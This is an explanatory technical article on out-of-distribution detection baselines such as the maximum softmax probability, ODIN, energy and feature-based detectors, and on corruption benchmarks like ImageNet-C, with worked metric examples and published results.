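# Out-of-distribution detection baselines and corruption benchmarks as measures of machine-learning reliability

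## Distribution shift and how it is scored

Researchers measure out-of-distribution detection and corruption robustness to find out whether a trained machine-learning model stays dependable when its inputs change. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. Developers train a classifier on labelled pictures and score it on other pictures from the same source. A high score does not show how well the classifier will do on pictures taken in fog or pictures of something not on the list.

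Two simple tests of how classifiers handle distribution shift became standard. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) checked whether a classifier's confidence drops on inputs it should not be classifying. It measured confidence by the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest probability the classifier assigns to any class. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a dataset of ordinary test photographs with blur, noise, weather effects and digital damage added by algorithm. It measured how much of their accuracy classifiers keep on these images. Both tests are easy to run and use fixed sets of images, so it is an open question what a good score implies about a system in use.

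### Classifiers, ImageNet and the softmax

ImageNet is a database of photographs arranged by WordNet, a hierarchy of English word meanings. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 headings. In this literature, "ImageNet" usually means the smaller selection described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). This selection has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The classes can be very narrow; 120 of them are dog breeds. Because the organisers withheld the test labels, researchers commonly test on the validation images instead. ImageNet-C consists of distorted copies of these validation images.

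To collect the pictures, the organisers entered each class name, along with translations into languages such as Chinese and Spanish, into image search engines. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to vote on whether each result showed the class. The resulting labels are accurate, with five errors found in a check of 1,500 test images. Validation accuracy is the share of validation images on which the classifier's top choice matches the label. Because these images were collected in the same way as the training images, it measures performance on pictures that a search engine returned for a class name and that several workers agreed showed the class.

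For each picture the classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K, for K classes, into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

If a classifier gives three classes logits of 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.67. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the MSP to 0.87. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that the exponential grows so fast that small additions to the logits can change the output substantially, and that the probabilities are rarely uniform, even for inputs unlike the training data.

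Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, so any information in their overall level is lost. Softmax also has no option for "none of these", so a three-class classifier shown a picture of some fourth thing must still divide all its probability among its three classes. The MSP baseline relies on the classifier dividing that probability more evenly than usual.

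### Covariate shift and semantic shift

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source and classes as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data can differ from the training data in two distinct ways, and papers are often imprecise about which one applies.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution P(X) of inputs X, while the relation P(Y|X) between inputs and their correct labels Y stays the same. The usual example is a blurred photograph of a dog, which looks different from the training images but still belongs to one of the model's classes. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list some everyday causes: a camera that starts producing blurred images, more rain or fog than the designers allowed for, and a model trained on daytime pictures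 but used at night. They also include a software module that assumes Celsius while the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit.

Under semantic shift, the input belongs to none of the training classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a user uploading a selfie to a food classifier, which has no correct label for it.

A reliable system should label the blurred dog a dog, and it should decline to classify the selfie or hand it to a person. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detection methods, even counts the blurred dog as in-distribution, because its label is still one of the training classes. ImageNet-C measures how often a classifier still labels images like the blurred dog correctly. The MSP baseline, when used for OOD detection, measures whether the classifier's confidence falls on images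 like the selfie. Confusing the two tasks is a problem because a detector that flags every blurred dog discards answers that the classifier might have got right.

Yang and colleagues allow exceptions for high-risk work such as medical image classification, where designers may want a model to refuse any input that deviates from its training data. Such inputs would include a blurred scan of a familiar disease.

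The two shifts are also harder to separate than their definitions suggest. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes, and a single image can involve both, such as a bicycle photographed at night and given to a system with no bicycle class. The assumption that P(Y|X) stays fixed holds by construction in ImageNet-C, because each distorted copy inherits the label of its original. But Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog often obscures what an object is, and past some strength the pixels no longer support the label. Hodge and colleagues add a case that involves neither a blurred image nor a new class. A rare European traffic sign, unlike a Chinese one, is within the scope of a sign detector built for Europe, but it may appear in too few training images for the model to learn it.

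### Thresholds and the three scores

A detector consists of a familiarity score, such as the MSP, and a threshold. It accepts inputs that score above the threshold and flags the rest. Raising the threshold flags more OOD inputs, but also more ID ones. Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector's performance. If 99 in 100 inputs are ID, a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate but detects no OOD inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel raised this problem and chose two measures that don't require a fixed threshold.

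The first metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves across its full range. The area equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so chance is 50% and a perfect ordering is 100%.

A small case can be done by hand. Suppose four ID inputs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and two OOD inputs score 0.6 and 0.3. That makes eight ID–OOD pairs. The ID scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 each beat both OOD scores, which gives six pairs in the right order. The ID score of 0.4 beats 0.3 but loses to 0.6. Seven pairs out of eight are right, so the AUROC is 87.5%. (By a rough scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel themselves call debatable, anything from 80% to 90% is "Good".)

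AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, depends on the ratio of ID to OOD inputs in the test set. One of the two is treated as the positive class, which the detector tries to find. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are positive, and recall is the share of positive inputs that are flagged. A detector that scores at random gets an AUPR roughly equal to the share of positives in the test set, so an AUPR means little unless that share is also reported. For example, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) used one OOD input for every five ID inputs throughout *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*.

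FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, measures a detector at a single threshold. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. A lower value is better. In the hand-worked case, there are only four ID inputs, so accepting 95% means accepting all of them. The threshold then has to be just below 0.4, so the detector wrongly accepts the OOD input at 0.6, and the FPR@95 is 50%.

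That reading takes ID as the positive class, and not everyone does. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, used it, and so does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich count OOD as positive, as do Zhang and colleagues. In their papers FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. The six scores above show how much the choice changes:

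| Measure on the same six scores | ID counted as positive | OOD counted as positive |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| AUPR (computed as average precision) | 95.0% | 83.3% |
| AUPR expected from random scores | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| FPR@95 | 50% (OOD inputs accepted) | 25% (ID inputs flagged) |

AUROC stays the same when the positive and negative classes are swapped, because the swap only reverses every comparison, but the other two measures change. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found papers using each convention and some that never state theirs, and they warn that the resulting FPR@95 figures are different metrics under one name. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Liang and colleagues report an FPR@95 of 34.7% for the MSP baseline against one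 OOD set, and Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich report 34.9% averaged over several. The similarity is a coincidence, since the first figure is the share of OOD images accepted and the second is the share of in-distribution images rejected.

From here on, FPR@95 means the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, unless stated otherwise. This definition also has a practical advantage: the threshold depends only on ID data, so a developer can set it before seeing any OOD inputs. Under the other convention, the threshold depends on the OOD test set and changes whenever that set changes, but a deployed system needs a single fixed threshold, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues stress.

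In one test, ODIN, Liang and colleagues' refinement of the MSP score, was applied to a CIFAR-10 classifier with a single threshold that accepted 95% of the ordinary test images. ODIN also accepted 4.3% of the images from Tiny ImageNet (a shrunken subset of ImageNet), 11.4% from a set of scene photographs and 50.9% from a set of house numbers. A second detector, SNGP, had its worst result on Tiny ImageNet, at 14.1%, and accepted only about 5% of the house numbers. FPR@95 therefore depends on both the detector and the particular pair of datasets, so a developer who does not know what unusual inputs to expect cannot simply carry the number over.

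AUROC does not measure how hard it is to choose a threshold. An AUROC of 100% guarantees only that some threshold separates the two test sets. If the highest OOD score is 0.50 and the lowest ID score is 0.51, the AUROC is perfect, but a threshold of 0.49 or 0.52 produces errors.

Neither measure reflects how rare OOD inputs are in practice. If a system processes 10,000 pictures a day, ten of them OOD, a detector with an FPR@95 of 50% catches five of the ten. It also flags about 500 ordinary pictures, so roughly one alarm in a hundred is real.

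Every image in ImageNet-C belongs to one of the classifier's 1,000 classes, so the score starts from the classifier's error rate. Hendrycks and Dietterich then divide that rate by the error rate of an older network.

### Place in the AI safety agenda

AI safety researchers took an interest in both tests because a confident classifier gives no warning when it is wrong. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed "robustness to distributional change" among five research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wanted models to perform well often on a new distribution, and to detect when they are performing badly so that they can act cautiously or ask a person. Corruption benchmarks address the first goal and OOD detection the second. The paper's examples include a cleaning robot that learned to clean factory floors and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office. Another is a safety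 check that relies on a trained model ("does my visual system believe this route is clear?") and may fail silently on unfamiliar data. The paper also calls the covariate-shift assumption very strong and impossible to test. Hendrycks and Gimpel cited it in their opening paragraph as a reason to estimate when a model is wrong.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) placed the two tests in separate parts of a research agenda. It cited ImageNet-C among existing benchmarks under "Robustness", the ability to withstand hazards, and the MSP baseline under "Monitoring", the ability to notice them. Dan Hendrycks is the first author of both tests and of the agenda, so this is partly his view of where his own work belongs. However, he is no longer the main advocate of linking distribution shift to safety. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) goes through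 the causes of distribution shift and matches each to a specific safety problem.

The 2021 agenda called for more demanding robustness benchmarks, with shifts severe enough to cause large drops in accuracy. It also called for detectors that catch nearly every anomaly with few false alarms, because operators stop responding when there are too many alarms. It reported that anomaly detectors for large-scale images still could not reliably flag random noise at the time.

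## The maximum softmax probability experiments

Hendrycks and Gimpel wanted to know whether a classifier's ordinary output already contains enough information to show which of its answers are unreliable. They left the classifier as it was, with no retraining and no extra parts. The method has four steps:

1. Run the trained classifier on an input.
2. Take the largest softmax output, the MSP.
3. Do the same for every other input and rank them all by MSP.
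4. Choose a threshold for accepting or flagging inputs.

The 2016 experiments stop after the third step because AUROC and AUPR don't require a threshold. Anyone who deploys the method does need a threshold, and so has to take the fourth step as well.

In the earlier three-class example, doubling the logits raised the MSP from 0.67 to 0.87. The predicted class does not change, because the first class has the largest logit both times. But with a threshold of 0.8, the detector flags the original logits and accepts the doubled ones.

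*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) lists the maximum softmax probability score as the earliest of nine OOD detection methods. Three of the other eight still rank inputs by a maximum softmax probability.

### Two tasks for one score

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the MSP for two tasks. The first, error detection, is to identify which in-distribution inputs the classifier mislabelled. The AUROC for this task is the probability that a random correctly classified input has a higher MSP than a random misclassified one. The second, OOD detection, is to identify which inputs came from somewhere other than the training source.

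The paper describes the ID inputs used for OOD detection inconsistently, in one place as the correctly classified test examples and in another as all the test examples. The reported proportions fit the first description better. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test sets are the same size, but ID images make up 49% of the mix with random noise for CIFAR-10 and 43% for CIFAR-100, whose classifier makes about four times as many errors. Leaving out misclassified images slightly inflates the MSP's measured performance, because they tend to have low scores and would be hard to tell from OOD images.

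In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out that the usual OOD test rewards a detector for accepting a familiar image even when the classifier gets it wrong. They recommend removing these misclassified images from tests on new classes.

### Results in vision, text and speech

For images, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small three-layer network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and larger convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. For text, they trained classifiers to judge whether film reviews from the IMDB website were positive or negative and to sort newsgroup posts by subject. They also trained taggers that label each word with its part of speech, one on the *Wall Street Journal* and one on tweets. The MSP separated right answers from wrong ones well above chance on every task:

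| Error detection | Test error | AUROC | Mean MSP on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.7% | 97% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 93% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 87% | 66% |
| IMDB film reviews | 11.9% | 82% | 74% |
| Newsgroup posts (15 subjects) | 7.3% | 89% | 53% |
| Part-of-speech tagging, newswire | 3.7% | 96% | 71% |
| Part-of-speech tagging, tweets | 12.6% | 89% | 69% |

Among the image classifiers, the AUROC falls as the error rate rises, so the score detects errors least well where detection would be most useful. The high AUROCs are also less impressive when errors are rare. With errors as the positive class, the AUPR on CIFAR-10 was 43%, far better than the 5% expected from a random score. Even so, averaged over recall levels, fewer than half of the flagged images were errors.

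The OOD inputs came from other datasets, random noise, or classes held out of training. SUN contains photographs of 397 kinds of scene, Omniglot contains handwritten characters, notMNIST contains letters in printed typefaces, and TIMIT is a speech corpus.

| Classifier trained on | OOD inputs | AUROC | Mean MSP on OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97% | 77% |
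| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88% | 77% |
| MNIST | Omniglot | 96% | 86% |
| MNIST | notMNIST | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| IMDB film reviews | Product reviews | 95% | 62% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 held-out newsgroups | 75% | 65% |
| Newswire tagging | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Newswire tagging | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |
| TIMIT speech | TIMIT with street noise | 100% | 52% |
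| TIMIT speech | Chinese speech | 85% | 64% |

The lowest AUROC, 61%, came from weblogs given to the newswire tagger. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute this to weblog prose being closer to newspaper prose than tweets are. The tagger's mean confidence on weblog words was 93%. The held-out newsgroups were also hard to detect, at 75%. But similarity does not explain every result, since the AUROC was 95% when they held 12 of 52 subjects out of a set of Reuters news stories.

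Hendrycks and Gimpel had to change the method for speech recognition. The recogniser predicts phones, the individual sounds of speech, but its training leads it to output a "blank" symbol at most moments and a phone only in short spikes. The blank therefore usually has the largest probability, which is high for both normal and abnormal audio. They dropped the blank's logit before applying the softmax, then mixed recordings of airports, streets, trains and other noisy places into the speech at 30% volume. People could still hear the speakers clearly, but the recogniser's transcription errors more than doubled. The AUROC was between 98% and 100% for all eight kinds of noise. They did not test error detection on speech, because a transcription can be partly wrong.

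These OOD sets mix the two kinds of shift. SUN scenes and held-out newsgroups are meant as semantic shift. But a product review is still positive or negative, a word in a tweet still has a part of speech, and noisy speech still contains the same phones. Flagging these inputs raises a detector's AUROC even though the classifier may have labelled them correctly.

### Ranking and calibrated confidence

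The MNIST classifier assigned random Gaussian noise an average MSP of 91%, even though the noise contains no digit, so the MSP is misleading if read as the probability of being correct. The AUROC for distinguishing the noise from digits was still 90%, because AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked. If every digit scored 0.99 and every noise image scored 0.91, the AUROC would be 100%, although the classifier would be highly confident about both.

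The central finding of the 2016 experiments was that the MSP is a poor absolute measure of confidence but useful for ranking inputs. The mean MSP on OOD inputs does not show how well the ranking works. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers both gave Gaussian noise a mean MSP of 77%, but the AUROC was 97% for CIFAR-10 and 88% for CIFAR-100.

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the inputs to which it gives an MSP of 0.8. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that newer networks were less well calibrated than older ones, despite having lower error rates. It recommended temperature scaling, which multiplies all the logits by one positive number. The developer picks the number that makes the probabilities best fit a held-out set of labelled examples. An overconfident classifier needs a number below one, which shrinks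 the gaps between logits.

Temperature scaling does not change accuracy, because multiplying the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property for every input.

Better calibration does not necessarily improve a detector. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) note in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that adjusting the MSP itself does not change the ranking of inputs if higher scores always map to higher scores. A detector that accepts the top 90% of inputs then accepts the same inputs as before. Temperature scaling, however, can reorder inputs because it acts on the logits before the softmax.

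A small example shows how. Compare one input with logits of 2, 1 and 0 and another with logits of 2, 0.7 and 0.7:

| Logits | MSP | MSP after doubling the logits |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| 2, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.647 | 0.871 |

The first input ranks higher before the doubling and lower after it. At small scales, all the rival classes affect the maximum softmax probability, and the second input has two moderate rivals. At larger scales, the strongest rival has the most effect, and the first input has the stronger one.

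In practice the reordering seems to matter little. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured error detection on CIFAR-10 with a residual network. The AUROC was 90.8% without temperature scaling, 89.2% with a temperature fitted on held-out data, and only 90.9% even with a temperature fitted on the test set. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), however, found that temperature scaling usually improved the ranking across 523 ImageNet classifiers. Rabanser and Papernot accept that such gains exist but argue that they are inherently limited, because the method adds no new information about which answers are wrong.

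Some training methods improve calibration but make the ranking worse. Zhu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 network with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies easily. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 15.0% to 5.7%, but the error-detection AUROC also fell slightly, from 84.9% to 84.6%. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty, reduced the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 90.1% to 81.4%. Zhu and colleagues attribute these drops to the methods lowering confidence on easy images as well as hard ones, which erases some of the difference in confidence that the detector relies on.

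Rounding can also spoil the ranking. A very confident classifier produces many probabilities so close to one that a computer stores them as exactly one, and the detector cannot rank those inputs. Jaeger and colleagues found this in a vision transformer that was 98.8% accurate on CIFAR-10. With the usual 32-bit numbers, rounding affected 82% of the images and the error-detection AUROC was 85.9%. With 64-bit numbers, the AUROC rose to 94.9%. Published comparisons that use the MSP as a baseline may therefore understate its performance because of rounding.

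### The detector based on reconstruction

Hendrycks and Gimpel built a second detector, the abnormality module, to show that the baseline could be beaten. They added a decoder that tries to rebuild the input from the classifier's internal features, and trained the decoder and classifier together on ordinary data. They then froze both and trained a small additional network on clean and artificially distorted training examples. This network draws on the reconstruction errors to score how normal an input looks.

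The speech experiment used a new, simpler recogniser that labels one short frame of audio at a time. Averaged over eight kinds of background noise and Chinese speech, the AUROC rose from 80% with the MSP to 97% with the abnormality module. For restaurant noise it rose from 68% to 95%. The module had trained only on white, brown and pink noise, which are synthetic hisses and rumbles, so what it learned carried over to real recordings.

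The MSP did badly here because the noise barely affected the classifier. The simpler recogniser mislabelled 29.7% of frames in clean audio and 30.4% in distorted audio, and its confidence also changed little. The earlier recogniser's errors more than doubled under the same kinds of noise, and its MSP results were 98% to 100%. The MSP seems to detect a shift mainly when the shift disrupts the classifier's predictions.

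Whether that is a weakness depends on the purpose. If the aim is to avoid wrong answers, detecting noise that doesn't reduce accuracy is of little use. But Hendrycks and Gimpel held that it may be important to know that an input is unusual even when the classifier handles it well. For example, an operator might want to know that a microphone is failing before the transcripts get worse.

On MNIST the average AUROC rose from 93% to 100%. The module had trained on digits that were blurred, rotated or mixed with Gaussian noise, so its perfect score on pure Gaussian noise is not very surprising. Its perfect scores on Omniglot and notMNIST are more impressive, since neither resembles those distortions. Hendrycks and Gimpel report module results only for speech and digits, and say it beats the baseline on some tasks but not all.

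### Doubt between known classes

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) measures how strongly the classifier favours one known class over the others. A scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 should get a low score, because both classes fit it. The MSP does not measure whether the input resembles the training data, so a strange image gets a high score if the classifier happens to favour one class strongly. Researchers later argued on theoretical grounds that uncertainty between classes and unfamiliarity with the input differ in principle as well as in practice.

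Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, attribute much of the MSP's success at detecting unfamiliar inputs to the way deep networks extract features. Training tunes a network's filters to patterns that distinguish the training classes. An unrelated image usually contains few of those patterns, so the activations in the final layer are weaker or occur in unusual combinations. Weaker activations shrink all the logits together, which lowers the MSP.

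They tested this idea by training a network on digits shrunk to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels, then feeding it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns that got the highest confidence were noisy, but all had features resembling those of digits.

The mechanism is only partly effective. Pearce and colleagues trained networks on five image datasets and tested each against the other four. The MSP averaged an AUROC of 87.7%, while a score that estimated how common an input's final-layer features were in the training data averaged 92.6%. They attribute most of the remaining shortfall to familiar and unfamiliar images that produce the same final-layer features, since no score computed from those features can tell such images apart. They also warn that their datasets have little ambiguity between classes. Where classes overlap more, many ordinary inputs have a low MSP because they are ambiguous,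 so unfamiliar ones stand out less.

Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, tested both uses of the score on one classifier that judges whether a recording of the brain's electrical activity is normal. They made OOD versions of the test recordings by changing technical settings, for example by supplying data at 200 samples a second to a model trained on data at 100. The correct diagnosis stays the same, so this is covariate shift, but accuracy still fell from 80.5% on the original recordings to 67.5% on an even mix of original and altered ones.

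The MSP had an AUROC of 38% as an OOD detector on this shift, which is worse than chance. The classifier's confidence tended to be higher on the altered recordings than on the originals. The MSP was useful, however, for detecting errors on the original recordings. The table shows the results when the system did not answer on the inputs that each method flagged. The comparison method, SITN, models the training recordings and does not use the classifier.

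| Inputs declined | Originals: share answered | Originals: accuracy | Mixed: share answered | Mixed: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Low MSP | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Flagged by SITN | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Flagged by either | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

On the mixed recordings, declining the low-MSP inputs removed more than a tenth of the answers and raised accuracy by less than two points. SITN removed about half of the mix, roughly the share that Bomatter and Gouk had altered, and restored accuracy to its original level. But SITN did almost nothing to reduce errors on ordinary recordings, where the MSP helped.

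The MSP has remained more competitive at detecting errors than at detecting new classes. Jaeger and colleagues compared it with later confidence scores on ordinary test images, corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes. Softmax-based scores were the best or close to the best on all but the new classes. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) likewise found no method that consistently beat softmax confidence at catching errors across its medical datasets. It also found that a method's OOD detection results did not reliably predict how well it caught misclassifications, so a developer who needs both has to test for both.

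## Comparing later detectors with the baseline

Most later detectors were designed to identify images of new classes better than the maximum softmax probability (MSP) does. Most of these are post-hoc detectors, which compute a new score from an already trained classifier and differ from the MSP mainly in which parts of the network they use. A smaller group of methods retrains the classifier on unfamiliar images.

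### Scores computed from the logits

Temperature scaling divides every logit z by a number T before the softmax:

$$S_i(x;T) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The ordinary MSP uses a temperature of T = 1. Liang and colleagues tried temperatures up to 1,000 for their detector ODIN. When T is that large, exp(−d/T) is almost exactly 1 − d/T, where d is the gap between the largest logit and another one, so ranking inputs by maximum probability is nearly the same as ranking them by average gap. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses the average gap itself as a score, called LogitGap. A refined version averages only over the highest-ranked classes, because the logits of very unlikely classes are mostly noise.

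ODIN's second step alters the image:

$$\tilde{x} = x - \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(-\nabla_x \log S_{\hat{y}}(x;T)\right)$$

The gradient shows which way to change each pixel to raise the score of the predicted class ŷ. ODIN moves every pixel by a small amount ε in that direction, runs the network again and uses the new score. This tends to raise scores more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN reduced the FPR@95 from 82.2% to 44.3% on shrunken Tiny ImageNet pictures and from 95.4% to 0.2% on Gaussian noise.

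These gains relied on tuning with images from the OOD test sets. Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each set and chose the T and ε that worked best on them. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) notes that this produces a different ε for every OOD set in the benchmark, and replaces the search with one that needs no OOD images. Liang and colleagues had reported that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant, but ODIN did worse than the plain MSP on CIFAR-10 in a later comparison that kept the tuning and test classes separate.

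Neither temperature scaling nor the average gap recovers the overall level of the logits, since both depend only on differences. Two other scores do use the level. The maximum logit is simply the largest z. The energy score, proposed by Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combines all the logits:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp(z_i/T)$$

Familiar inputs should have low energy, so detectors use −E as the familiarity score. With T = 1 this is the log-sum-exp of the logits. Three sets of logits show what each score keeps:

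| Score | Logits 2, 1, 0 | Logits 10, 9, 8 | Logits 10, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Average gap | 1.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Maximum logit | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Negative energy | 2.4 | 10.4 | 10.0 |

The maximum logit and the energy separate the first two sets, which the MSP cannot do. However, they score 10, 9 and 8 at least as high as 10, 0 and 0, while the MSP gives 10, 9 and 8 a lower score because the classifier is far less sure of its answer there.

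An identity connects energy and the MSP:

$$\log \mathrm{MSP} = z_{\max} - \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp(z_i)$$

The log of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) equals the largest logit minus the negative energy. Liu and colleagues argue that both terms tend to be larger for familiar inputs, so the subtraction removes useful information. In their example, a CIFAR-10 classifier was shown a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number. The MSPs were 1.0 and 0.99, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

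"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" argues that ordinary training lowers the energy of familiar inputs by raising the logit of the correct class. This tends to happen but is not guaranteed, because adding the same number to every logit of an input changes its energy but not the training loss. How informative the energy score is therefore depends on the network.

The evidence that later detectors improve on the baseline is mixed. On Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, energy reduced the average FPR@95 over six OOD sets from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose by only one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on the texture and house-number sets. Müller and Hein (2025) later tested 44 ImageNet classifiers in *Mahalanobis++*. The average FPR@95 was 52.7% for the MSP, 53.0% for energy and 49.0% for the maximum logit. For one classifier, a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet's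 1,000 classes, energy accepted 90.9% of the OOD images, compared with 61.4% for the MSP.

### Scores computed from internal features

A network's last layer computes the logits from a list of numbers, the features φ(x), which can run to a thousand or more per image. Several detectors measure how unusual the features are. The Mahalanobis detector takes the average feature vector μ of the training images in each class c, and a single covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around those averages. It then computes

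$$d_c(x) = (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

for every class and uses the negative of the smallest distance as the familiarity score. The matrix Σ⁻¹ expresses deviations in units of their normal spread. If one feature usually varies by 10 and another, independent feature by 1, a deviation of 5 adds 0.25 to the distance in the first case and 25 in the second. The method assumes that the features of every class form a bell-shaped cloud, and that all the clouds have the same shape.

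A variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, also fits a single Gaussian distribution to the whole training set and subtracts an image's distance to it from the image's distance to the nearest class. This gives less weight to features that familiar and unfamiliar images share.

The k-nearest-neighbour detector (KNN) makes no assumption about shape. It scales each feature vector to length one and measures the distance to the k-th closest training image:

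$$S_{\mathrm{KNN}}(x) = -\left\lVert \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert} - \frac{\phi(x_{(k)})}{\lVert\phi(x_{(k)})\rVert} \right\rVert$$

ReAct and ASH modify the features and then compute the logits and an energy score as usual. ReAct caps every feature at a ceiling c, replacing φⱼ with min(φⱼ, c), so that a few extreme features cannot produce a large logit. ASH sets the smallest features, often most of them, to zero and simplifies or rescales the rest. With features of 5, 3, 1 and 0.5, ReAct with a ceiling of 2 reduces the two largest, giving 2, 2, 1 and 0.5. ASH with half the features removed keeps those two, giving 5, 3, 0 and 0 before rescaling.

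ViM combines features and logits. It finds the main directions in which training features vary and measures how much of an input's feature vector lies outside them. A rescaled version of that amount, v, becomes the logit of an extra "virtual" class, and the OOD score is the probability of that class:

$$p_{\mathrm{virtual}} = \frac{e^{v}}{e^{v} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i}}$$

With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and a virtual logit v of 3, the softmax probability of the virtual class is 20.1 divided by 31.2, or 0.64. Ranking inputs by this probability is equivalent to ranking them by v plus the energy, so ViM is an energy score with a correction for unusual features.

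These methods need more access to the model. *IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) sorts detectors by whether they need only the model's outputs, its gradients as well, or its internal features. A customer of an online service that returns only probabilities can compute the MSP and apply temperature scaling, but cannot compute the energy, because the probabilities don't preserve the overall level of the logits. ODIN's pixel changes need gradients, and feature-based scores need the network's internal features. Zhang and colleagues found that the MSP, the maximum logit and ReAct added little running time, while KNN and ASH could take orders of magnitude longer. KNN also has to store features of the training images, which could expose private data.

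### Training on outliers

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, retrains the classifier with a collection of unfamiliar images. It adds a second term to the usual loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{in}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{out}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x)\right]$$

The first term is small when the classifier gives the correct label y a high probability on ordinary images. The second is smallest when the classifier divides its probability equally among all K classes on an outlier, and λ sets the weight of this second term. After training, the detector still uses the MSP as its score.

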